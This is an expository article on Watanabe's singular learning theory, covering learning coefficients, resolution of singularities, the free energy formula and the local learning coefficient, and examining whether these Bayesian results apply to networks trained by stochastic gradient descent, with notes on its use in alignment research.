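# Applying Bayesian singular learning theory to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

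## Bayesian learning, gradient descent and singular models

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian learning behaves in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions, such as neural networks. Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory for more than two decades, and since about 2020 a small group of researchers has been trying to use it to understand deep learning and thereby make AI systems safer. Watanabe's theorems concern a probability distribution over all possible settings of a network's weights, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which ends with one setting. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts the solutions that gradient descent reaches.

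### Two ways of learning from data

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters, a list of numbers w = (w_1, ..., w_d). In a neural network the parameters are the weights, and there may be billions of them. For a prediction task, the model with parameters w assigns to each input x a distribution p(y | x, w) over outputs y. In regression, the network usually computes a number f(x, w), and the model treats y as f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

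Suppose that n training examples come independently from a true distribution that nobody knows. The likelihood of w is the probability that the model with parameters w assigns to the observed outputs, which is the product of the n terms p(y_i | x_i, w). Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with the training loss:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

The likelihood is then exp(−n L_n(w)). In the regression case, the training loss L_n is half the mean squared error plus a constant. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(y | x, w) over the true distribution, which is the average loss on fresh examples. Engineers want L to be low but can compute only L_n. L cannot go below a certain floor, because the outputs themselves are noisy. The amount by which L(w) exceeds this floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w), which is zero exactly when the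 model with parameters w reproduces the true distribution.

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters that expresses which of them are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes's rule combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior:

p(w | data) = φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) / Z_n

Here Z_n is the integral of the numerator over all parameters, which makes the total probability 1. The posterior probability of a region of weights therefore depends on its training loss and its prior volume. At n = 1,000, a region whose training loss is 0.001 higher than another's has about 2.7 times less posterior probability for equal prior volume, so it still has more if its prior volume is three times as large. At n = 10,000, the same loss difference reduces the posterior probability by a factor of about 22,000.

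The Bayesian learner predicts the output for a new input x by averaging p(y | x, w) over all parameter settings w, weighted by their posterior probability, rather than by choosing a single w.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) works differently. Training begins at random weights. At each step the computer takes a small random batch of examples, calculates the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a short distance downhill:

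w_new = w_old − η × (gradient of the batch loss at w_old)

The number η is the learning rate. Training stops after some number of steps, and the final weights are the endpoint. Each run gives one endpoint, and a deployed network makes its predictions from those weights alone.

### A model with two crossing lines

Classical theorems about posteriors hold for regular models. Under Watanabe's definition, which Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) adopt in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, a model is regular if different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive-definite, and therefore invertible. Otherwise, the model is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the model's distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. Its (i, j) entry is the expected product of the derivatives of log p(y | x, w) with respect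 to w_i and w_j, which reduces in the regression case to the expected product of the derivatives of f. Where the matrix has no inverse, a small step in some direction leaves the distribution unchanged to first order.

The first example is a regular model, y = a + bx plus noise, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The truth is pure noise, so the best parameters are a = 0 and b = 0. Then K(a, b) = (a² + b²)/2, which is a round bowl with a single lowest point, and the Fisher information matrix is the identity. As the number of samples n grows, the posterior shrinks to a Gaussian around that point, with a width of about 1/√n in both directions.

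Now keep the same data and change the model to y = abx plus noise. It still has two parameters, but only their product matters. The true slope is zero, and

K(a, b) = a²b²/2

which is, up to the factor of one half, the loss that Levine uses to introduce the subject. It equals zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The optimal set is thus the whole a-axis together with the whole b-axis, two lines that cross at the origin. The settings (2, 0), (0, 5) and (0, 0) all describe the same flat line, and no quantity of data could tell them apart.

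The derivatives of abx with respect to a and b are bx and ax, so the Fisher information matrix has the rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0, so the matrix is not invertible anywhere in the plane. At (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the loss is flat along the a-axis and rises quadratically as b changes. At the origin, every entry of the matrix is zero, and the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance along the diagonal a = b.

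If the true slope were 2, the optimal set would be the hyperbola ab = 2, a smooth curve with no crossing. The model would still be singular, since (1, 2) and (2, 1) give the same line. The crossing appears only when the true slope is 0, because then if one parameter is 0, the other has no effect.

The training loss also depends only on the product ab, so the posterior concentrates in a strip around the two lines and never shrinks to a point, however large n becomes. With n = 10,000, the data determine the product to within about 0.01, so b can vary by about ±0.01 at a = 1 and by about ±0.1 at a = 0.1. The strip is wider near the crossing, which is why the geometry of singular points enters the theory. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerated loss goes to zero.

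### Why neural networks are singular

The two-parameter model is a tiny neural network with one hidden unit, no nonlinearity, an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b. When b = 0, changing a has no effect on the output. Likewise, in a large network, changing a neuron's incoming weights has no effect on the output if all its outgoing weights are zero.

Networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, have a further redundancy at almost every setting of the weights. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds to its input) by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Each hidden neuron therefore has a curve of equivalent settings. Murfet and colleagues use this to derive a differential equation that the network's function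 satisfies, and conclude from it that the Fisher information matrix is not invertible at any nontrivial weight vector.

Watanabe's theorems require K to be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near each point, and the kink in ReLU can break this requirement. Murfet and colleagues checked how much this matters by estimating learning coefficients for ReLU networks with 21 parameters and for the same networks with a smooth function that closely approximates ReLU. The two sets of estimates agreed to within 0.004, on values a little above 0.5, which is reassuring for networks of this size.

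Singularity also undermines the Laplace approximation, a standard shortcut that replaces the posterior with a Gaussian. The Gaussian's spread comes from the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives at a minimum, and at a singular minimum that matrix has no inverse. When Murfet and colleagues applied the approximation to the last two layers of small networks, its predictions were too poor for them to fit a finite rate of improvement with n. It also did badly on the last layer alone, where they had expected it to be sound, so singularity may not explain the whole failure.

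### From Watanabe to AI alignment

By 2020, statisticians had known for close to twenty years that neural networks are singular, and Watanabe had published a book on the subject in 2009, but deep learning researchers had made little use of this work. That year, in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, a group at the University of Melbourne invited them to use it. The paper's list of open problems began with the relation between SGD and the posterior. It also included the lack of any method for estimating learning coefficients in modern networks, and the standard theorems' assumption that the model can represent the data distribution exactly, which is rarely true for real data.

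In October 2023, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Announcing Timaeus*, introduced an AI safety research group that would work on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, a programme that uses tools from the theory to study how structure forms inside networks during training. In a progress update on its first four months, Timaeus listed among its main uncertainties whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities at sufficient scale, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models.

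*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of why singular learning theory matters for alignment. Developers try to get the behaviour they want from a model mostly by choosing its training data. Two networks can fit that data equally well but compute their answers in different ways and behave differently in new situations. In Bayesian learning, a large region of simple weights with a slightly higher loss can hold more posterior probability than a small region of complex weights with a lower loss, as in the arithmetic above for n = 1,000. If the simple solution is a misaligned shortcut and the complex one is what the developers wanted, the posterior can favour the shortcut for a range of n. The argument applies to actual training only if SGD favours the same weights as the posterior, with more training steps acting like more data.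 The paper states this as a hypothesis.

Papers from 2026 by Timaeus researchers may carry the affiliation "Resolution", a separate nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute founded in June 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch under its original name, Sequent. Two weeks later the founders discovered that a formal verification startup already had that name and switched to Resolution. Irving, in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, explains that the new name alludes partly to resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that rewrites a singular shape, such as a pair of crossing lines, in coordinates where it is easy to analyse. Resolution's launch post lists Daniel Murfet, until then head of research at Timaeus, among the founders, and the research directors report to Irving, according to the same post.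 Singular learning theory is now one of several lines of work at Resolution, alongside topics such as debate between AI systems and game theory.

This move has already benefited the theory. AI agents directed by a Resolution researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Heisuke Hironaka's theorem that singularities can always be resolved, on which Watanabe's results rest. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, the work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in computing, and produced about 600,000 lines of code in the proof language Lean. The team has since used this library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

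### Where the theorems and the training differ

A Lean proof establishes what follows from Watanabe's assumptions, but not whether a network trained by SGD satisfies them. There are four separate reasons why such a network may not.

Watanabe's formula for prediction error applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, but a deployed network uses a single set of weights. The difference hardly matters for regular models, because the posterior average, the maximum-likelihood weights and the most probable weights under the posterior all have the same leading error, d/(2n). In singular models these errors differ, and Murfet and colleagues note that the single-point error is generally larger. They tested this on small networks by training all the layers to a single point, then sampling from the posterior over only the last one or two layers. Averaging over the samples gave lower error than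 the single point in all four architectures. The slope of error against 1/n fell from 5.3 to 3.1 in one architecture, but only from 1.44 to 1.29 in another.

The theorems describe what happens as n grows while the model stays fixed. In the model y = abx, the weights with the lowest training loss on a finite sample lie on a hyperbola ab = c, where c is the slope that best fits the noise, typically about 0.01 in size when n = 10,000. This hyperbola passes about 0.14 from the origin, where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross. The crossing determines the behaviour in the limit, but at any finite n it is not among the best-fitting weights unless c happens to be exactly zero.

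The local learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the population loss, but even a perfect optimiser that reached the hyperbola would stop where the population loss is slightly above its minimum and its gradient is not zero. Real runs stop when the training budget ends, perhaps near a saddle point. Levine points out that the definition fails at a saddle point because some nearby weights have a lower loss than the saddle point itself, so the volume of weights that are "almost as good" does not shrink to zero as the tolerance does.

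The Bayesian posterior weights a region of parameter space by its volume and its loss, regardless of how training might reach it. SGD follows a path from a starting point, so where it ends can depend on where it starts. For example, training the model y = abx with very small steps leaves a² − b² unchanged, because the gradients for a and b are the same number multiplied by b and a respectively. If the best-fitting slope is close to zero, a run that starts at (2, 0.5) ends near (1.94, 0), and one that starts at (0.5, 2) ends near (0, 1.94). Samples from the posterior would cover both places and the low-loss region connecting them, whatever the starting point. Larger steps and batch noise can change this behaviour, and researchers disagree about how closely they make SGD resemble a sampler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who base their case for alignment on the Bayesian theory, concede that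 SGD does not necessarily reach the weights the posterior makes most probable.

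## The learning coefficient and Watanabe's free energy formula

Predicting where the posterior concentrates requires measuring volumes in parameter space. Near the best parameters of a singular model, these volumes can be far larger than expected from the number of parameters. The learning coefficient λ describes how they shrink as the allowed excess loss approaches zero, and Watanabe's free energy formula links λ to the posterior.

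### Volumes of near-optimal parameters

Let w_0 be a parameter setting with the lowest population loss that the model can reach. From here on, K(w) stands for the excess loss L(w) − L(w_0), which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence whenever the model can represent the true distribution exactly. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the prior probability of all settings with K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

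V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. A smooth prior that is positive at the best settings affects only c, so the examples below use plain area.

For K = w_1² + w_2², the parameter values with K < ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

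*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this bowl with the loss K = w_1² w_2⁴, where I let both parameters run from −1 to 1. A setting has K < ε when |w_1| < √ε / w_2². Every w_1 qualifies when |w_2| is below ε^(1/4), and integrating over the rest of the square brings the total area to 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. At ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal settings fill 19% of the square, while the disc fills less than 0.01%. Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000 and the other region's by a factor of about ten.

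The model y = abx with a true slope of zero has K = a²b²/2, and its optimal set is a pair of crossing lines. The region of the same square where a²b² < ε has area 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The factor of one half in K does not affect λ or m. If the true slope is 2, the optimal set is a hyperbola, which has no crossing, and λ is still 1/2 but m falls to 1. The pair (λ, m) therefore depends on the data distribution as well as the model.

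When m = 1, λ can be read as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small tolerance, since specifying a set of volume V takes about −log₂ V bits. The bowl needs one extra bit, and w_1² w_2⁴ needs a quarter of a bit.

### Resolution of singularities

These areas were easy to compute because the losses were either a bowl or a product of powers. The general case relies on products of powers. Suppose a single parameter u has loss u^(2k) and a prior density proportional to |u|^h near zero. The loss is below ε when |u| < ε^(1/(2k)), and the prior probability of that interval is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several parameters and a loss u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), each parameter has its own exponent (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest exponent gives the largest probability when ε is small, so it determines λ. The number of parameters that share the smallest exponent is m, and each one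 after the first contributes a factor of log(1/ε).

Most losses are not products of powers, but Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities makes them so. For any analytic K ≥ 0 there is a change of coordinates w = g(u), pieced together from finitely many overlapping patches. In each patch, K(g(u)) is a product of even powers. The prior, multiplied by the Jacobian determinant of g (the factor by which g stretches volume), is |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| times a smooth positive function. Then

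λ = the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all patches and all j

Many different maps g resolve the same singularity, and all of them give the same λ and m.

The bowl K = w_1² + w_2² is a sum, so it needs resolving. Substituting w_1 = u_1 and w_2 = u_1 u_2 gives K = u_1²(1 + u_2²). The factor 1 + u_2² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. The Jacobian determinant has absolute value |u_1|, so k = 1 and h = 1, and the formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This agrees with the exponent found from the area of the disc. A second patch, with w_1 and w_2 swapped, gives the same value.

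The same substitution in d dimensions has the Jacobian determinant |u_1|^(d−1), which gives λ = d/2. Every regular model whose prior is positive at the best setting has this value, because its loss near that single best setting is a sum of d squares in suitable coordinates.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, resolves a harder case, a neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. One of the four patches keeps a and b and replaces c with a new coordinate s, where c = ab(bs − 1). Then ab + c = ab²s, so K = a²b⁴(s² + 1), and the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant is |ab²|. The exponent for a is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the exponent for b is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch gives a lower value, so λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three parameters.

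*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives two rules that avoid much of this calculation. When a loss is the sum of losses in separate parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs, and when it is the product of such losses, its learning coefficient is the smallest of theirs. The bowl therefore has 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and w_1² w_2⁴ has the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4. If the prior is positive at some best setting where the matrix of second derivatives is not invertible, λ is less than d/2. If the best settings form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from it, λ is half the number of those directions. This is why researchers often describe 2λ as an effective number of parameters, although it need not be a whole number and is 1/2 for w_1² w_2⁴.

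The volume law follows from the resolution through a zeta function, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior. In resolved coordinates this integral splits into one-variable integrals, from which we can see where it becomes infinite. For w_1² w_2⁴ on the square with a constant density of 1, it equals 4/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). The pole nearest zero is a simple pole at z = −1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. For a²b² the function is 4/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. An inverse Mellin transform, a relative of the inverse Fourier transform, converts each pole into a power of ε.

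These calculations quickly become difficult. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024), nobody had derived λ for any deep nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it by sampling.

### The free energy formula

The free energy F_n is −log Z_n, where Z_n is the posterior's normalising integral. Watanabe's theorem, which Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, restate in its current form, is that under the hypotheses listed below

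F_n = n L_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1)

The term O_P(1) is a random remainder that does not grow with n. For any probability below 1, there is a fixed bound that the remainder's size stays within, with at least that probability, for each large n. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the formula reduces to the one behind the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to compare models.

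The λ log n term comes from a rough argument. If we ignore sampling noise, the integrand is exp(−nK(w)) times the prior. The exponential is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to zero where K is well above it, so the integral is about V(1/n), which is c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant. For the bowl, exp(−n(w_1² + w_2²)) integrates to π/n over the plane, and the negative logarithm of that is log n − log π, which agrees with λ = 1.

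The difficulty in the full proof is the noise. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes the excess training loss K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w_0) as

K_n(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) ξ_n(w)

where ξ_n(w) is the sampling fluctuation at w, divided by √K(w) to put it on a common scale. On the optimal set K is zero and ξ_n is 0/0, so it has no definite value exactly where the posterior concentrates. Resolution removes the problem. In the new coordinates √K is, up to sign, a product of powers u_1^(k_1) ⋯ u_d^(k_d). For each example x, the log-likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log p(x | w_0) − log p(x | w) is divisible by that product, provided that f satisfies a condition on its variance. The fluctuation ξ_n is then a well-defined function of u, even on the optimal set. As n grows, it converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set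 of points have a joint Gaussian distribution.

The next step is to substitute t = nK(g(u)). The exponent −nK_n becomes −t + √t ξ_n(u), in which n no longer appears explicitly. The remaining dependence on n comes from the volume law, and the result is

Z_n ≈ exp(−n L_n(w_0)) × (log n)^(m−1) n^(−λ) × (a random integral that converges in distribution)

Taking minus the logarithm of this gives the formula, and the random integral produces the O_P(1) term. Parameters far from the optimal set contribute an exponentially small amount.

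F_n is also a code length, the number of nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) needed to encode the data with the model and prior. Troiani and Murfet connect it to the Solomonoff distribution, which assigns a probability to a string of bits by summing 2^(−length) over all programs that produce it. They prove that, for any computable model that meets Watanabe's hypotheses, the negative log of the data's Solomonoff probability is at most n L_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_P(1). This is only an upper bound, because programs unrelated to the model may give the data a much higher probability.

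### Prediction error

The probability that the Bayesian learner assigns to example n + 1 after seeing the first n is Z_(n+1)/Z_n. Its expected loss on a new example is therefore the expected increase in free energy, E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n]. When n increases by one, n L(w_0) grows by L(w_0) and λ log n grows by about λ/n. This suggests that

expected Bayesian generalisation error = λ/n + o(1/n)

where the generalisation error is the loss of the posterior-averaged prediction minus L(w_0), and o(1/n) is a term that shrinks faster than 1/n. Subtracting one large-sample formula from another does not prove this, because the remainder could change by more than λ/n from one step to the next. Watanabe proves the result separately, by analysing how the log-likelihood ratio varies under the posterior.

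At n = 10,000, a regular model with 1,000 parameters has an expected error of about 0.05, while a singular model of the same size with λ = 50 has one of about 0.005. This advantage applies to predictions averaged over the posterior. For the single parameter setting with the lowest training loss, Watanabe finds that the error depends on the largest value of ξ_n² on the optimal set. A larger optimal set has more places where noise can produce a good fit by chance, so the degeneracy that lowers the error of the averaged prediction can raise the error of this single setting.

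### The hypotheses, and which are doubtful for networks

The two formulas hold under these conditions:

- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The parameter space is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Analytic inequalities describe its boundary, and a best setting w_0 lies in its interior.
- The log-likelihood ratio f(x, w) is an analytic function of w.
- The ratio has relatively finite variance: for some constant C, the expected value of f(x, w)² is at most C K(w) for all w near the optimal set.
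- The prior is smooth and positive at the best settings.
- The model and the prior stay fixed while n grows.

Whether examples are independent depends partly on what counts as an example. Tokens within a text depend on one another, but Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, treat each whole sequence as an independent draw.

Compactness seems a mild assumption, since a researcher can confine the weights to a very large box, but requiring the best setting to be in the interior is more restrictive. If a classifier can label every possible input correctly and the labels contain no noise, scaling up its outputs always lowers the cross-entropy loss. No finite setting is then the best, and the lowest loss within any box is on its boundary.

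The condition on the prior is a minor worry, because weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, which is positive everywhere. The condition excludes Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" prior proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Jeffreys' prior is zero at singularities, and Watanabe notes that it makes λ at least d/2, so singularities no longer bring λ below d/2.

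The loss of a ReLU network is only piecewise analytic, so it violates the theory's assumption of analyticity. Pepin Lehalleur (2024) suggests in the lecture slides *Singular learning theory* that mathematicians could rebuild the theory for such functions, though this would be technically daunting. Researchers usually treat ReLU networks as close enough to analytic, and the comparison by Murfet and colleagues supports this for very small networks.

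Relatively finite variance is the most doubtful condition for networks trained on real data. It holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly or if the problem is regular. Watanabe states that it fails in general when neither is true, and neither is normally true for a network fitted to text or photographs. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is in their experiments on real data. In their synthetic-data experiments, it holds by construction because a target network generates the labels.

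The condition implies that all the best settings give the same distribution. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) work out how the free energy behaves when they do not, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. Their example fits a single sigmoid neuron, σ(ax + b), to a symmetric function that rises, stays flat and then falls. A sigmoid can only rise or fall, so the neuron has two equally good fits, a = 5.13 and a = −5.13, both with b = 7.71. These fits are mirror images, so they make different predictions.

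In such cases the expected free energy contains an extra term −μ√n, with μ positive in this example. The term arises because sampling noise makes the training losses of the two fits differ by an amount of order 1/√n, even though their population losses are equal. Multiplying by n makes this difference of order √n, which grows faster than log n, so the term eventually outweighs λ log n. The expected loss in the generalisation formula also changes, to L(w_0) − μ/(2√n), which is below the loss of the best single setting. This is possible because the two fits occasionally have nearly equal training loss, and the posterior then averages two different functions, which predicts better than either one.

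The formula assumes a fixed model, but in practice developers enlarge their networks along with their datasets. Watanabe notes in the 2024 review that even a huge sample size "is far smaller than the infinity for the deep neural network". The O_P(1) remainder raises a similar difficulty because it describes a limit and, as *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out, gives no explicit control at any finite n.

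### The local learning coefficient

The global λ describes the most degenerate of the best settings in the whole parameter space, but a trained network sits at one place, which may be nowhere near them. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient (LLC) for a single setting w*. It needs three conditions:

- w* is a local minimum of the population loss L.
- There is a closed ball B around w* on which L is never lower than L(w*).
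- No setting in B with the same loss as w* is more degenerate, meaning that none has a smaller learning coefficient of its own.

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings in B with L(w) − L(w*) < ε. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) again behaves as a constant times ε^(λ(w*)) (−log ε)^(m(w*)−1), and the exponent λ(w*) is the LLC. The loss at w* may be well above the global minimum.

The loss w_1² w_2⁴ shows why the third condition is needed. At the point (0, 0.5) the loss is flat along w_2 and quadratic in w_1, so the LLC is 1/2. A ball of radius 0.4 around this point gives that value. A ball of radius 0.6 also contains points on the line w_2 = 0, where the coefficient is 1/4, so the volume shrinks with exponent 1/4 instead. A small enough ball always meets the third condition, but the definition doesn't specify how small it must be for a particular network.

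If the relatively finite variance condition also holds inside the ball, the free energy restricted to the ball is

F_n(B) = n L_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O_P(1)

This local condition is weaker than the global one. Nagayasu and Watanabe's sigmoid neuron violates the global condition because it has two mirror-image fits, but the problem is regular around each fit, with λ = 1. The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among the global minima.

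### Why a change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged

A measure of a network's complexity should not depend on how the network is parameterized. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU neuron, for example, can change the curvature of the loss without changing the network's function. This changes measures of "flatness" that rely on second derivatives, but not the LLC.

Lau and colleagues give a short proof. Let ψ be a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, and let the loss at ψ(w) in the new coordinates equal the loss at w in the old ones. The volume of near-optimal settings in the new coordinates is the integral of |det Dψ|, the Jacobian determinant of ψ, over the near-optimal settings in the old ones. Near w* this determinant stays between two positive constants c_1 and c_2, so

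c_1 V(ε) ≤ V_new(ε) ≤ c_2 V(ε)

Multiplying a volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants cannot change the power of ε or of log ε, so λ(w*) and m(w*) are the same in both coordinate systems.

A change of coordinates can change the volumes. If w = 10u, the loss w² becomes 100u², and the interval of near-optimal values is ten times shorter at every ε, though its length is still proportional to √ε. Only the limiting exponent is invariant, so an estimate made at a finite tolerance may depend on the coordinates.

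This proof does not cover the maps that resolve singularities. For example, the substitution w_1 = u_1, w_2 = u_1 u_2 sends the whole line u_1 = 0 to a single point, so it has no inverse there and its Jacobian determinant is zero. The exponents h_j in the resolution formula account for the zeros of the Jacobian determinant.

### Two competing regions

The local formula lets us calculate which region of parameter space holds most of the posterior. A region's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Z_n is a sum of integrals over a few regions, so its negative logarithm is close to the smallest of their free energies. Watanabe concludes that F_n is the minimum over regions of n L(w_k) + λ_k log n, up to terms of order log log n, where w_k is the best setting in region k.

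Suppose that region A has an excess loss of 0.01 and a learning coefficient of 10, and that region B has an excess loss of zero and a learning coefficient of 60. Apart from the smaller terms,

F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 50 log n

At n = 10,000 the difference is 100 − 461 = −361, so region A holds essentially all the posterior probability despite its higher loss. The difference reaches zero when n = 5,000 log n, near n = 54,500, and region B dominates beyond that point. The switch is abrupt, with the odds going from about 126 to 1 in favour of A at n = 54,000 to about 70 to 1 in favour of B at n = 55,000.

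| Training examples n | 0.01n | 50 log n | F_A − F_B | Region with more posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 345 | −335 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | −361 | A |
| 50,000 | 500 | 541 | −41 | A |
| 60,000 | 600 | 550 | +50 | B |

In an actual sample, the crossing would deviate from 54,500 because the training losses in the free energy fluctuate. If region B contains the true distribution, the difference n L_n(w_A) − n L_n(w_B) has a standard deviation of about 33 at this sample size, enough to move the crossing by about 3,600 examples in either direction. The neglected constants would also move it, by about 110 examples for each unit by which they differ between the two regions.

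The posterior does not always concentrate in the region that predicts best, as Watanabe also notes. Averaging predictions within region A gives an expected error of about 0.01 + 10/n, and within region B about 60/n. B therefore predicts better once n exceeds 5,000, but the posterior stays in A until n reaches 54,500. At n = 20,000, the expected errors are 0.0105 for A and 0.003 for B. If A is the shortcut and B the solution that the developers wanted, the posterior needs more than ten times as much data to move to B as B needs to predict better than A.

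The trade-off disappears when the losses are equal. Levine points out that among parameter settings that fit the truth exactly, those with the most degenerate neighbourhoods gain a growing share of the posterior as n increases. If regions A and B both had zero excess loss, the odds in favour of A would grow in proportion to n^50, so more data would never shift the posterior to B.

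## Do the large-sample formulas hold for networks with more parameters than data?

The comparison between regions A and B kept two terms of the free energy, n times the loss and λ log n, and dropped the others. Watanabe's theorem justifies this when the number of examples n grows and the model stays fixed. Researchers often want to apply the result to networks with many more weights than training examples, where the dropped terms can be larger than λ log n and the training loss can be a poor estimate of the population loss.

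### The terms that the formula drops

The bound on the remainder and the sample size at which it starts to apply both depend on the model, the prior and the data distribution. A network twice as wide is a different model, so its bound may be much larger.

The λ log n term outgrows any constant, but slowly, because log n is only 9.2 at n = 10,000 and 27.6 at a trillion. A constant equal to 10λ exceeds λ log n until n is about 22,000, and is still more than a third of λ log n at a trillion. The (m − 1) log log n term also becomes negligible slowly. For example, the loss a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. As ε shrinks, the area of the region where this loss is below ε shrinks with an exponent that approaches λ, but the exponent is only 0.41 at ε = 1/10,000 and 0.47 at one trillionth.

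Estimates of λ improve just as slowly. Takio and Suzuki (2025) show in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* that three estimators built on WBIC, Watanabe's sampling-based approximation to the free energy, have errors of order 1/√(log n). Increasing n from ten thousand to a trillion shrinks such an error by a factor of only 1.7.

In the two-region example, suppose that the dropped terms add 200 more to the free energy of region B than to that of region A. Then

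F_A − F_B = 0.01n − 50 log n − 200

This difference reaches zero near n = 76,200 instead of n = 54,500. Between those sample sizes, the two-term formula wrongly places the posterior in B instead of A.

A difference of 200 is easy to produce. If the loss rises as hw²/2 from its lowest point along one direction in parameter space, and the weight w has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ, then for large n that direction adds about ½ log(nhσ²) to the free energy. The formula includes only ½ log n, so it omits ½ log(hσ²). If the best settings in regions A and B form smooth surfaces, A has 20 such directions and B has 120. When hσ² is 55 in each of the 100 extra directions, the omitted term is about 2 per direction, or 200 in total. A best weight that lies two prior standard deviations from the centre of the prior also adds 2, because the prior density is lower there.

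These constants add up over directions, so a network with ten times as many constrained directions can have a constant ten times as large. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) gives an approximate free energy for a network with a Gaussian prior, which contains half the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, one for each weight.

### A loss that changes its exponent

The dropped terms may also fail to be constant over the sample sizes that matter. Consider a model with one parameter and the excess loss

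K(w) = 0.01w² + w⁴

Very close to zero, the quadratic term dominates, so the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as √ε and λ = 1/2. Beyond |w| = 0.1, the quartic term is larger. At n = 1,000, the posterior extends to weights with K(w) around 1/1,000, or |w| of about 0.16, where the quartic term is nearly three times the quadratic one.

To see the effect, multiply n by the posterior mean of K. If we ignore sampling noise and use a flat prior, this number is the slope of the free energy against log n, and it tends to λ as n grows. It equals 1/2 at every n for a loss of w² and 1/4 at every n for a loss of w⁴. For the mixed loss it drifts from one to the other:

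| Sample size n | n × posterior mean of K |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

The value stays closer to 1/4 than to 1/2 until n is about 12,000. Someone who measured it at n = 1,000 would report 0.30, which correctly describes the posterior at that sample size but is 40% below the true learning coefficient. (Researchers usually sample from a tempered posterior, in which n times the inverse temperature β takes the place of n, so the choice of β affects which value they see.)

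The drift can also be downward. The loss w⁴/(w² + 0.0001) behaves like w², which has λ = 1/2, until n is around 10,000. But near zero the loss is approximately quartic, so its true λ is 1/4.

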